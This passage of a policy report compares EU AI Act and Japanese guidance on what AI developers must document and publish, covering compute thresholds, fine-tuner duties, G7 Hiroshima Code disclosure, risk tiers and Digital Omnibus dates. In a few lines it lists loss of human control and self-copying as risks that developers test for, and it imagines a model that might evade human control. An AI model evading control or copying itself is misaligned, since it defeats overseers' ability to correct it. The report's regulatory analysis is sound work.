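The same threshold can also cover too many models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models said they had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

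Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also offer the option of a moving threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. They acknowledge that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. The threshold therefore needs to rise with the leading models if a regulator wants early warning of new abilities, but fall if the regulator wants to control every model with a certain dangerous ability.

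The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated as of 27 July 2026. The Commission must update the figure by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so a change would not need a new law from the Parliament and Council. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This seems unfortunate, because a higher threshold would leave a larger number of capable models to designation, which relies on those criteria.

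### Who carries the duty

The company that trains a model and puts it on the EU market remains its provider through its own later updates, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's lifecycle. Whether another company becomes a provider depends on how much it changes the model.

An integrator, a company that only builds the model into a service, has duties for the resulting system, while the developer keeps the duties for the model. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the integrator becomes the model's provider if the developer has expressly excluded use in the EU and the integrator sells its service there anyway. The integrator would then have to assess the risks of a model it didn't train and may know little about. A free and open-source licence wouldn't remove the systemic-risk duties.

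A company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that this test applies only to downstream companies, not the original developer. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification.

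For the model with 400 billion parameters, the limit of a third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A software company that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of bank records uses 2.4 × 10^21, one five-thousandth of the limit. The company would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission set the limit high on purpose. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

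Fine-tuners often can't do this calculation because the developer hasn't published the original model's training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the limit is then a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 1.4 trillion tokens in this example. A fine-tuner that doesn't know the original figure can therefore face a much lower limit than one that does.

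| What the software company does | Role in Japan | Who has the EU duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Builds it into an assistant unchanged | AI provider | Laboratory |
| Fine-tunes it on a billion tokens | AI developer and AI provider | Laboratory |
| Trains it further on 6 trillion tokens | AI developer and AI provider | Software company for the modification, laboratory for the original |
| Builds it into an EU service although the laboratory excluded the EU | AI provider | Software company |

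Japan sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning, so even a little makes the software company an AI developer. The definition leaves open whether its fine-tuned copy of a leading model is itself an "advanced AI system". The company has not advanced the technology, but it sells a model about as capable as the original.

The one-third test is lenient given how much a small amount of training can change a model. If later training took 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, it took a quarter as much as the main run. That training turned the base model into a reasoning model, yet an outside company that did the same work on somebody else's base model would stay under the limit. The Commission could still find a significant change, since the test is only an indicator, but a company planning its compliance will probably rely on the number. Another Joint Research Centre study proposes judging modified models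 by how their behaviour changes, which fits the legal question better but requires testing each model.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models a company never releases may still fall under the EU AI Act. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. On that reading, the Act would cover a laboratory that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers could open accounts.

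## What Japan asks providers of advanced systems to publish

Most of what Japan asks developers of advanced AI systems to publish comes from the G7's Hiroshima Process. In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 asks developers to disclose their standing policies on AI governance and risk management (action 5) and to publish a report on each significant release (action 3). Japan's ministries included both requests in the *AI Guidelines for Business*, but in March 2026 they changed how strongly they recommend them.

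### The fifth action, clause by clause

The fifth action, as published on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a one-sentence heading and four short paragraphs. The G7 treats all the policies alike in the heading but uses different verbs and qualifiers for them in the paragraphs.

The G7's firmest wording concerns governance policies, which it expects organisations to "establish and disclose" together with the "organizational mechanisms" for carrying them out, such as committees, responsible officers and procedures. A company that publishes its AI principles but not who applies them has met only part of this request. IBM's Responsible Technology Board is one such mechanism, and the ministries added it to their case studies in 2026, according to their account of that year's changes, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). The company should also disclose how it evaluates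 and reduces risks, "where feasible throughout the AI lifecycle". This qualifier limits how much of the lifecycle the processes must cover, but doesn't make disclosure optional.

The G7 says risk-management policies should follow a risk-based approach and apply a "risk management framework", a set method for finding and treating risks, across the life cycle "as appropriate and relevant". It doesn't specify which framework, so a company could use NIST's or write its own. The G7 also says companies should update the policies regularly.

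The G7 says organisations should disclose their privacy policies "where appropriate", and that the policies should cover personal data, user prompts and the system's outputs. People type medical details and business secrets into chatbots, and a model's outputs can reveal or invent facts about a real person. The G7 doesn't say when disclosure would be inappropriate, but a model used only by its developer's own researchers might be one case.

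The heading also mentions "mitigation measures", but the paragraphs don't make clear whether a company should disclose the measures themselves or only its policies on them. If only the policies are required, a company could say that it blocks requests for help with weapons without describing the filter. That seems sensible, since a full description would help people get round it.

Under the last paragraph, organisations should have policies, procedures and training so that employees know their own duties and their employer's risk practices. The G7 doesn't ask organisations to disclose any of this separately.

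| Element | Disclosure | Main qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Governance policies and the bodies that carry them out | Expected | Risk processes cover the life cycle "where feasible" |
| Risk-management policies | Requested | Framework applies "as appropriate and relevant" |
| Privacy policies | Only "where appropriate" | None on content |
| Mitigation measures | In the heading only | Unclear whether the measures or the policies on them |
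| Regular updating | No separate request | No interval |
| Staff training | No separate request | None |

The G7 also doesn't say in the fifth action to whom a company should disclose its policies. It writes "publicly report" in the third action but only "disclose" in the fifth. The Japanese translation has the same difference, with 公表 (making public) in the third action and 開示 (disclosing, which can mean to a particular person) in the fifth. A company could therefore argue that it meets the request by sending its policy to customers under a confidentiality agreement. That reading is possible but weak, because the ministries use 公表 for the same sort of policy in their advice to businesses in general, and it would be odd to expect less openness from the developers of the most advanced systems.

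### Reports on individual releases

Under the third action, organisations should publish "transparency reports" with meaningful information on all new significant releases of advanced systems. The G7 lists four things that such reports and the accompanying technical documents should include, for example:

- details of evaluations for safety, security and societal risks and for risks to human rights
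- what the model can do, and limitations serious enough to affect where people should use it
- a discussion of its effects and risks, such as discrimination and threats to privacy
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, where the developer used it to decide whether the model was ready to leave development

Companies should keep the reports up to date and make them clear enough for customers and users to interpret the model's output. The G7 doesn't define a "significant" release. A new flagship model must count as one, but it is harder to classify an update that keeps the model's name and makes it much better at writing malicious code.

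A policy sets out in advance what the whole organisation will do, while a transparency report describes what the developer found about one model. Suppose a laboratory's policy is not to release a model if testers can get usable instructions for attacking a power grid in more than 1% of attempts. Its report shows that testers succeeded in 3 of 200 attempts before the laboratory added a filter, and in 1 of 200 afterwards. A reader with both documents can see that the model first failed the laboratory's test, at 1.5%, and then passed, at 0.5%. The reader can also object that 200 attempts are too few, because the true rate could still be above 1%.

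Outsiders need the policy to tell whether the laboratory set a limit before it saw the results, and the report to tell whether it ran the test.

The Guiding Principles of the Hiroshima Process are less detailed than the Code. The third principle calls for transparency reports but omits the Code's four-item list. The fifth still calls for organisations to disclose their governance policies and mechanisms, but omits the passages on a risk-management framework, regular updates and staff training. These omissions matter in Japan because the ministries now recommend the two documents with different force.

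### How the Japanese guidelines carry the requests over

Part 2 C of the guidelines contains a weaker version of the request that applies to every business. On accountability, the two ministries advise every business to establish and publish policies on AI governance and privacy "as necessary". Each business decides what is necessary. It should also appoint someone responsible for accountability and regularly explain to stakeholders how it follows the guidelines, including the known risks of its systems and its measures against them.

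The ministries say that informing stakeholders doesn't necessarily mean disclosing algorithms or source code. A business may protect privacy and trade secrets as long as it provides the information that is reasonable for the technology and its use.

Part 2 D quotes the headings of the eleven Hiroshima principles and adds a twelfth principle on trustworthy use and digital literacy. All AI actors should apply the eleven "when and as relevant and appropriate", but only developers can apply some elements. For example, a bank that uses a chatbot can't red-team a model before its release, but it can publish who in the bank is responsible for the chatbot.

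Under Part 2 E, businesses should also tell outside stakeholders what their governance goals are and how well they are carrying them out. Businesses may set out these goals in an "AI policy" or under another name, and may include aims such as greater diversity. For example, a company that publishes a goal of answering every complaint about a wrongful rejection within ten days should also tell stakeholders how often it does so. The fifth action includes no equivalent request for progress reports.

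In Part 3, the ministries ask all AI developers to tell stakeholders about their systems' foreseeable risks, safety mechanisms, intended scope of use, faults and updates, and about how they collect training data. Developers can pass this information on through the companies that build services on their models. They should also document their development process, as far as possible in a form that third parties can verify, although according to a note they don't have to disclose all of these documents. For developers of advanced systems, Part 3 also includes the Hiroshima Code, with longer versions of the third and fifth actions.

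Under Part 4, an AI provider should explain in plain language that a service uses AI, what the service is suitable for, its known risks and any incidents. The provider should also draw up terms of service and "present privacy policies". This privacy advice is firmer than the Code's advice to developers, which is qualified by "where appropriate". For governance policies, Part 4 refers providers back to Part 2 D.

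The software company that sells a loan assistant to a bank would therefore give the bank its privacy policy, its terms of service and an account of the assistant's risks. It would also disclose a governance policy to the extent relevant to its role. It wouldn't have to report on how the laboratory tested the underlying model, but it could pass on the laboratory's report. The Japanese text, unlike the English translation, also says providers could answer most of the questions in the OECD-hosted reporting framework.

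Companies can also consult the Article 13 guideline of 19 December 2025 when they decide what to publish. In a footnote to the preface of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the two ministries say the Article 13 guideline is meant to encourage voluntary and proactive efforts, which suggests that it doesn't require companies to publish anything.

### What Version 1.2 changed

Developers of advanced systems "should comply with" the Code under Version 1.1, but "are encouraged to refer to" it under Version 1.2. The marked-up Japanese original from 総務省, the communications ministry, confirms the change, replacing 遵守すべきである (should comply) with 参照することが望ましい (it is desirable to refer to). A developer could read the Code, decide not to apply parts of it, and still follow the new advice.

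The headings changed in the same direction. The contents page of 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）概要* (2025) lists the appendix on the Code as "matters to be observed" (遵守すべき事項) in developing advanced systems. In 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), the heading is just the name of the Code.

| Passage | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2 D, addressees | Businesses involved in advanced AI systems | Businesses involved in any AI system |
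| Part 2 D, verb | Should comply | Should act in accordance with |
| Part 3, developers of advanced systems | Should comply with Part 2 D and the Code | Encouraged to refer to the Code |
| Part 4, providers | Those handling advanced systems should comply within the appropriate scope | All should act in accordance with Part 2 D |

The extension in the first row probably has little practical effect, although it looks large. The eleven principles in Part 2 D still concern the design, provision and use of advanced AI systems, so the maker of a simple spam filter, though now among the addressees, has little to apply. A company that builds a service on a leading model was already covered in Version 1.1.

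Part 3 of Version 1.2 also reproduces the Code's paragraphs, while Version 1.1 apparently had only summaries of them there. That would explain why Part 3 grew from five pages to eight, judging by the contents page of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025). In the old summary of the fifth action, developers should develop, implement, disclose and update a governance policy "if possible". In the full text, "where feasible" limits only how much of the life cycle the policy's processes cover.

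Removing the summaries also removed at least one request. The third item in Part 2 D previously called for businesses to publish a reasonable explanation of their decisions, starting with the source of the data. The G7's third action includes nothing so specific. Part 2 C still recommends keeping data sources and decisions traceable, but not publishing them.

The ministries softened the request to developers, widened its audience with little practical effect, and made its content more detailed. Developers of advanced systems are also AI actors, so they "should" still follow the principles in Part 2 D, including the one on disclosing governance and risk-management policies. The weaker verb applies to the provisions found only in the Code: the list of contents for transparency reports, the risk-management framework, regular updates and staff training.

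In their account of the changes, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry say only that this revision changed some of the documents the guidelines refer to. They do not explain the new verb. They may have thought "should comply" too strong for a voluntary code. But the G7 calls on organisations in the Code itself to "abide by" the actions, so Japan's current advice to developers is weaker than the Code it refers them to.

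Neither version is binding, so the change did not alter any developer's legal duties, but it could matter in contracts. If a laboratory promised a customer in 2025 that it would follow the guidelines, the customer could argue that this included complying with the Code. If the laboratory made the same promise today, it could reply that it only had to consult the Code.

### A policy that would meet the request

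This outline is for a fictional laboratory that trains a leading model and sells access to it. The numbers and job titles are examples, and some entries go further than the Japanese and G7 texts.

| Part of the policy | What the laboratory writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models the policy covers, its version and date, and who approved it | Laboratory's own addition |
| Responsibility | The chief risk officer is responsible for AI risk and can stop a release; a safety committee reviews each decision | Fifth action, disclosure expected |
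| Finding risks | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, self-copying, discrimination and privacy breaches | First and fifth actions |
| Judging risks | The highest risk it accepts in each area, and the test result that would exceed it | Risk-based approach; the exact limits are the laboratory's own |
| Reducing risks | Stronger safeguards for each higher level of risk, and the level at which it won't release | Fifth action, heading |
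| Life cycle | Checks before training, before release, every six months in use and at withdrawal | Fifth action, "where feasible" |
| Privacy | How long it keeps prompts, who can read them, whether it trains on them, and how people can complain about outputs | Fifth action, "where appropriate" |
| Staff | Training before anyone gets access to an unreleased model, then every year | Fifth action, no separate request to disclose |
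| Review | Every 12 months and within 30 days of a serious incident, with a list of changes | Fifth action, "regularly"; the interval is the laboratory's own |
| Progress | A yearly account of which goals it met and missed | Part 2 E |
| Release reports | A link to the test results for each significant release | Third action |
| Omissions | What it has left out of the public version, and why | Laboratory's own addition |

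The entry on judging risks should be specific enough for outsiders to check. A provider could write, for example, "Before each release, at least 20 outside specialists spend two weeks trying to get help from the system with biological weapons. If any of them gets help they could not have found in published sources, the chief risk officer holds the release until a repeat test finds no such help." After a release, a reader could check the transparency report for the number of specialists, the length of the test and the result.

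The laboratory could also write something much shorter:

"The chief technology officer and the AI committee are responsible for AI risk. They identify, assess and reduce risks before development, before release and during use, with stronger measures for greater risks. Our separate privacy policy covers personal data, prompts and outputs. We train all staff in these procedures and review this policy regularly."

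These four sentences touch on nearly everything in the fifth action. A critic could say they give too little detail for a leading laboratory, because the G7 wants organisations to follow the actions in a manner "commensurate to the risks". The laboratory could answer that the phrase applies to its safety measures, not the length of its documents. Neither the G7 nor the ministries have set a standard that would settle the argument.

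### What the texts leave open

The fifth action leaves timing as open as length and detail. A company has no deadline for publishing its first policy and no stated duty to publish it before releasing a model. Updating the policy "regularly" could mean every three months or every three years. An update can also weaken a policy. If the laboratory raised its limit for successful attacks from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 the day before a release, that would still count as an update, and the fifth action would not require the laboratory to announce the change or keep the old version online.

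Companies also have wide discretion over what to withhold. They can legitimately withhold trade secrets and safeguard details that could help attackers. But they could give the same reasons for withholding the test limits, which outsiders need to judge a release decision. The texts don't require a company to mark what it has removed or to show the full version to anyone else. The outline's entry on omissions would at least tell readers that something was missing.

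The independent external testing in the first action covers only the systems, so it doesn't make up for the lack of outside checks on policies. A tester might find a model safe enough without learning that the laboratory had skipped much of its own procedure.

The Japanese government has been more specific elsewhere without creating penalties. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office put forward a draft code on generative AI and intellectual property, which the lawyer 渡邉 (2026), in *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, describes as "comply or explain", meaning that a company either follows a principle or says why it doesn't. Companies would publish an outline of their practices on their corporate websites and set up a way to answer enquiries from rights holders and users. A company without these arrangements would have to say so and explain when it would finish them. The Cabinet Office would publish a list of companies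 that had accepted the code. A similar rule for governance policies would specify where to publish them and make it easier to see which companies hadn't, though it wouldn't by itself show whether companies followed their policies.

The ministries could fill some of these gaps in a later edition. According to *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, a presentation by an economy ministry official (永野, 2025), they revise the guidelines about once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 both appeared in late March, so the next is likely around March 2027. The only addition they have signalled so far is a fuller treatment of agentic AI. A company whose policy refers to the guidelines should name the version. Otherwise, a new edition could change the company's commitment even if its policy stays the same, as may already have happened in March 2026.

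## What the EU AI Act requires providers to write, file and publish

Japan's guidance doesn't settle who should receive an AI company's policies. The EU AI Act specifies a recipient for most documents, usually an authority or a business customer, and the public receives much less. The last row of the table comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and the other rows come from the Act. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises those models.

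| Document | Who can read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management records for a high-risk system | Provider's staff; authorities on request | Article 9 |
| Quality-management policies | Provider's staff; authorities on request | Article 17 |
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | Authorities on request; an outside assessor if the law requires one | Article 11 |
| Instructions for use | Business customers; usually also the public, through an EU database | Articles 13 and 49 |
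| Registration entry | Usually the public | Article 49 |
| Technical documentation for a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities on request | Article 53 |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Article 53 |
| Copyright policy | Provider's staff; no outside reader named | Article 53 |
| Summary of training content | The public | Article 53 |
| Reports of serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Article 55 |
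| Safety and security framework, model reports | AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Code of practice |

### Records for a high-risk system

Take the software company that sells a bank an assistant for assessing loan applications. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the company will need a risk-management system once the rules start to apply. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, describes a continuous process over the system's whole life. The provider must:

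1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended
2. estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate any other risks that emerge from data on actual use
4. adopt measures against the risks it has identified

The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance. The software company might allow the assistant to wrongly mark down at most 2% of applicants who would have repaid, and allow the rates for women and men to differ by at most half a percentage point. Suppose it tests the assistant on 2,500 women and 2,500 men who repaid their loans, and the assistant marks down 55 of the women and 35 of the men. The overall rate is 1.8%, which passes. But the rates are 2.2% for women and 1.4% for men, so the assistant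 fails the second test because the difference is 0.8 percentage points.

Article 9 requires the provider to document its risk management, but not to show the documents to loan applicants or anyone else outside the company. The provider first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though an authority can disagree later. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

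The nearest EU equivalent to Japan's governance policy is the quality management system. Under the European Commission's *Article 17* text, a provider of high-risk systems must have written policies, procedures and instructions on at least 13 subjects, including testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and risk management. The provider must also have an accountability framework, one of the 13 subjects, that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A European standard for AI quality management systems, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

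If the bank built the assistant itself, it could mostly rely on the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes. It would still need the risk-management system, monitoring after release and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

Before the system goes on the market, the provider must write technical documentation demonstrating that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also keep the documentation up to date. *Annex IV* lists the required contents, starting with the system's purpose and versions and including a detailed description of the risk-management system, so an authority that asks for the file will learn how the provider manages risk. The provider must keep the file available for ten years after the system goes on the market.

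But an authority may never ask for the file. For most listed uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider checks its own file and signs a declaration that the system complies. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly deal with some biometric systems and with AI in products that already need an outside assessment. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, they examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keep the quality system under surveillance.

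### What customers and the public can read

Article 13 requires the software company to give the bank instructions for use, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The instructions must state how accurate the assistant was in testing, which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous or unfair, how staff should supervise it and what maintenance it needs. The company must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which leaves some room for argument over whether it must report any difference in performance between women and men.

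These instructions reach more readers than Article 13 suggests. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register most systems with listed high-risk uses before release. Each entry in the EU registration database includes the electronic instructions for use, a copy of the declaration of conformity and a short description of the system's data and operating logic, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. The public can read the database, except for entries in certain security-related areas, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A rejected loan applicant could therefore look up the assistant's stated accuracy and known risks.

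Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section of the EU database that the public can't see, without the instructions for use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, doesn't go into the EU database.

Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption, because their system has a listed use but poses no significant risk, must also register. Until July 2026 they had to include a short summary of their reasons. The Digital Omnibus removed that requirement, along with the requirement to list the countries where the system is on sale. A journalist looking up a CV-sorting tool will see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the tool meets it. Article 49 still refers to one of the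 deleted items, so anyone drafting a registration should check the draft against the amended annex.

When public bodies register their use of a high-risk system, they must include a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment and, where one exists, of their data protection impact assessment. Providers have no similar duty to summarise their risk-management records.

### Whether a provider must publish its risk policy

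None of the five articles on high-risk systems requires a provider to publish its risk-management policy. Articles 9 and 17 require providers to write documents but not to publish them. The technical documentation under Article 11 is for authorities and notified bodies, and the instructions under Article 13 are for customers. Article 49 makes some documents public through an entry in an EU database, but the risk-management policy isn't among them. The entry has an optional field for a web link, which a provider could use for its policy.

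The public can still learn something about the risks from the instructions, which must include foreseeable circumstances that could lead to harm. Those are often the most useful part for the people affected. But the instructions don't have to include the thresholds the company set before testing, the measures it considered and rejected, or its reasons for accepting the remaining risk, so an outsider can't tell from them whether the software company set its half-point limit before or after the test.

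Under Article 77, as amended by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. If the authority doesn't have the documents, it can request them from the provider. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination could complain to an equality body, which might then be able to read documentation that the applicant can't see.

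### Documents for every general-purpose model

The laboratory that trained the model behind the assistant has different duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires it to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including evaluation results, and to give this to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask.

It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to have a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act, though the laboratory may protect trade secrets. The minimum information listed in the Act is mostly technical, such as input formats, the licence and the origin of the training data, and doesn't include the laboratory's risk policy. The software company may need more than that to assess the risks of its loan assistant. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires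 the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs.

The laboratory's copyright policy is the only policy that Article 53 expressly requires. It must cover how the laboratory identifies and respects rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The laboratory doesn't have to publish it.

Article 53 requires every model provider to publish only one document, a summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office's July 2025 template for this summary covers the main datasets, licensed and scraped material, user data and synthetic data. A large provider names the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it scraped from them. The summary is useful to publishers and artists who want to know if a company used their work, but it reveals little about whether the model could help someone attack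 a hospital's computers.

Providers of free and open-source models don't need to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies if the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of the most capable models four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must document any serious incident and report it to the AI Office without undue delay. And they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

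Article 55 doesn't mention a written safety policy. A company could hardly assess and reduce systemic risks without some written procedure, and its technical documentation must describe its evaluation methods and results. But the detailed framework that people usually associate with the EU rules comes from the code of practice.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the article's four duties into ten commitments for companies that sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

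### From the framework to the release decision

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must be ready within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It covers:

- the points during development at which the company will run extra, lighter tests
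- its risk tiers, and the safeguards it will need at each tier
- its estimate of when its models will reach a tier that none of them has reached yet
- whether and how outside opinions, including those of governments, affect its decisions
- who in the company is responsible for what

The company must review the framework at least once a year. When it changes the text, it must record what changed and why, with a version number and date.

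The company then identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose. Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched for evaluators and found none.

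The company uses risk tiers to interpret the results. For the four compulsory risks, it must define the tiers by measurable model capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities. The tiers below are invented examples for a laboratory that tests whether its model can break into a simulated company network without help.

| Tier | Successful attempts | What the laboratory does |
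|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Releases the model with ordinary filters |
| 2 | From 1% to 10% | Adds stricter filters, identity checks and monitoring |
| 3 | Over 10% | Doesn't release the model |

Suppose the model succeeds in 7% of attempts, which puts it in tier 2. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests and for improvements after release. With an earlier model, users found better prompts that raised the success rate by half. A similar improvement would raise the rate from 7% to 10.5%, so the laboratory should treat the model as tier 3.

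The laboratory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. Samwald and colleagues didn't set a common limit for acceptable risk, so the laboratory chooses its own. But it must justify its risk tiers in its own framework, and the AI Office reads the justification. NIST's framework also lets a company set its own risk tolerance, but doesn't require it to justify that choice to anyone outside the company.

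METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document could look like for a fictional developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the EU chapter and partly on California's law on frontier AI. It includes sections on outside assessors, staff responsibilities and a healthy "risk culture", so it would also cover much of Japan's fifth action.

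### What the AI Office receives and what becomes public

For each model, the signatory writes a report on how it applied the framework. The report describes the model, the test results, the safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. It must also explain why the signatory thinks the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. In the example, the laboratory might write that its reasoning fails if anyone gets the success rate above 10%, so the AI Office would know what to look for after release.

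| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework and updates | Within five business days of the company confirming them |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report |
| First report on a serious incident | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

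Signatories must update a model report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, and normally every six months for their most capable models.

A signatory has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards if published or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report on a model that is similar to or safer than one already assessed. If this is true of all its models, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework either.

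This condition is hard to apply. If the laboratory's model is good at finding flaws in banking software, publication would clearly help reduce the risk, because banks could use the information to protect themselves. If the model might evade human control, the laboratory could argue that only its own engineers and the AI Office can do anything about it. Outside researchers would reply that they can't find mistakes in an assessment they haven't seen. Their argument seems better, because developers have limited means of noticing their own blind spots. But the signatory makes the first judgement, and the chapter has no test for when publication is "necessary".

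The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, also encourage publication but do not require it. For the transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) offers a Model Documentation Form that signatories can fill in to meet their duties under Article 53. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this information. The copyright chapter encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

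### Who signed the code

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developers were on the list.

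A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties. Under Articles 53 and 55, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta would have to show this for all its duties, and xAI for transparency and copyright. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that these companies compare their measures with the code's and explain the differences in a gap analysis. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information.

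Signing a code of practice doesn't prove that a provider complies with the Act. The Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity, so the law doesn't assume that a signatory complies. European harmonised standards will create that presumption for the duties they cover. Until then, a signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that it has broken the Act.

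The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, but the legislators explained that providers can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission assessed this code as adequate in August 2025.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

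The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Parliament and the Council postponed these rules because technical standards were late and several countries hadn't set up their authorities. The delay is 16 months for listed uses and a year for AI in regulated products.

| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025 |
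| The same duties for models on the market before that date | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's enforcement against model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes, and marking AI content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Bans on AI for intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses (Articles 9, 11, 13 and 17) | 2 December 2027 |
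| High-risk AI in regulated products (same articles) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

In December 2026, the documentation duties for general-purpose models are in force, but those for high-risk systems aren't, so the software company doesn't yet have to write the policies that Article 17 requires.

The start date for registration is less clear. The legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the high-risk chapter, but the registration duty in Article 49 is in Section 5. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Section 1 contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and nearly all of them are postponed. The sensible reading is that providers don't have to register anything until those rules apply, but the amending text doesn't settle the point.

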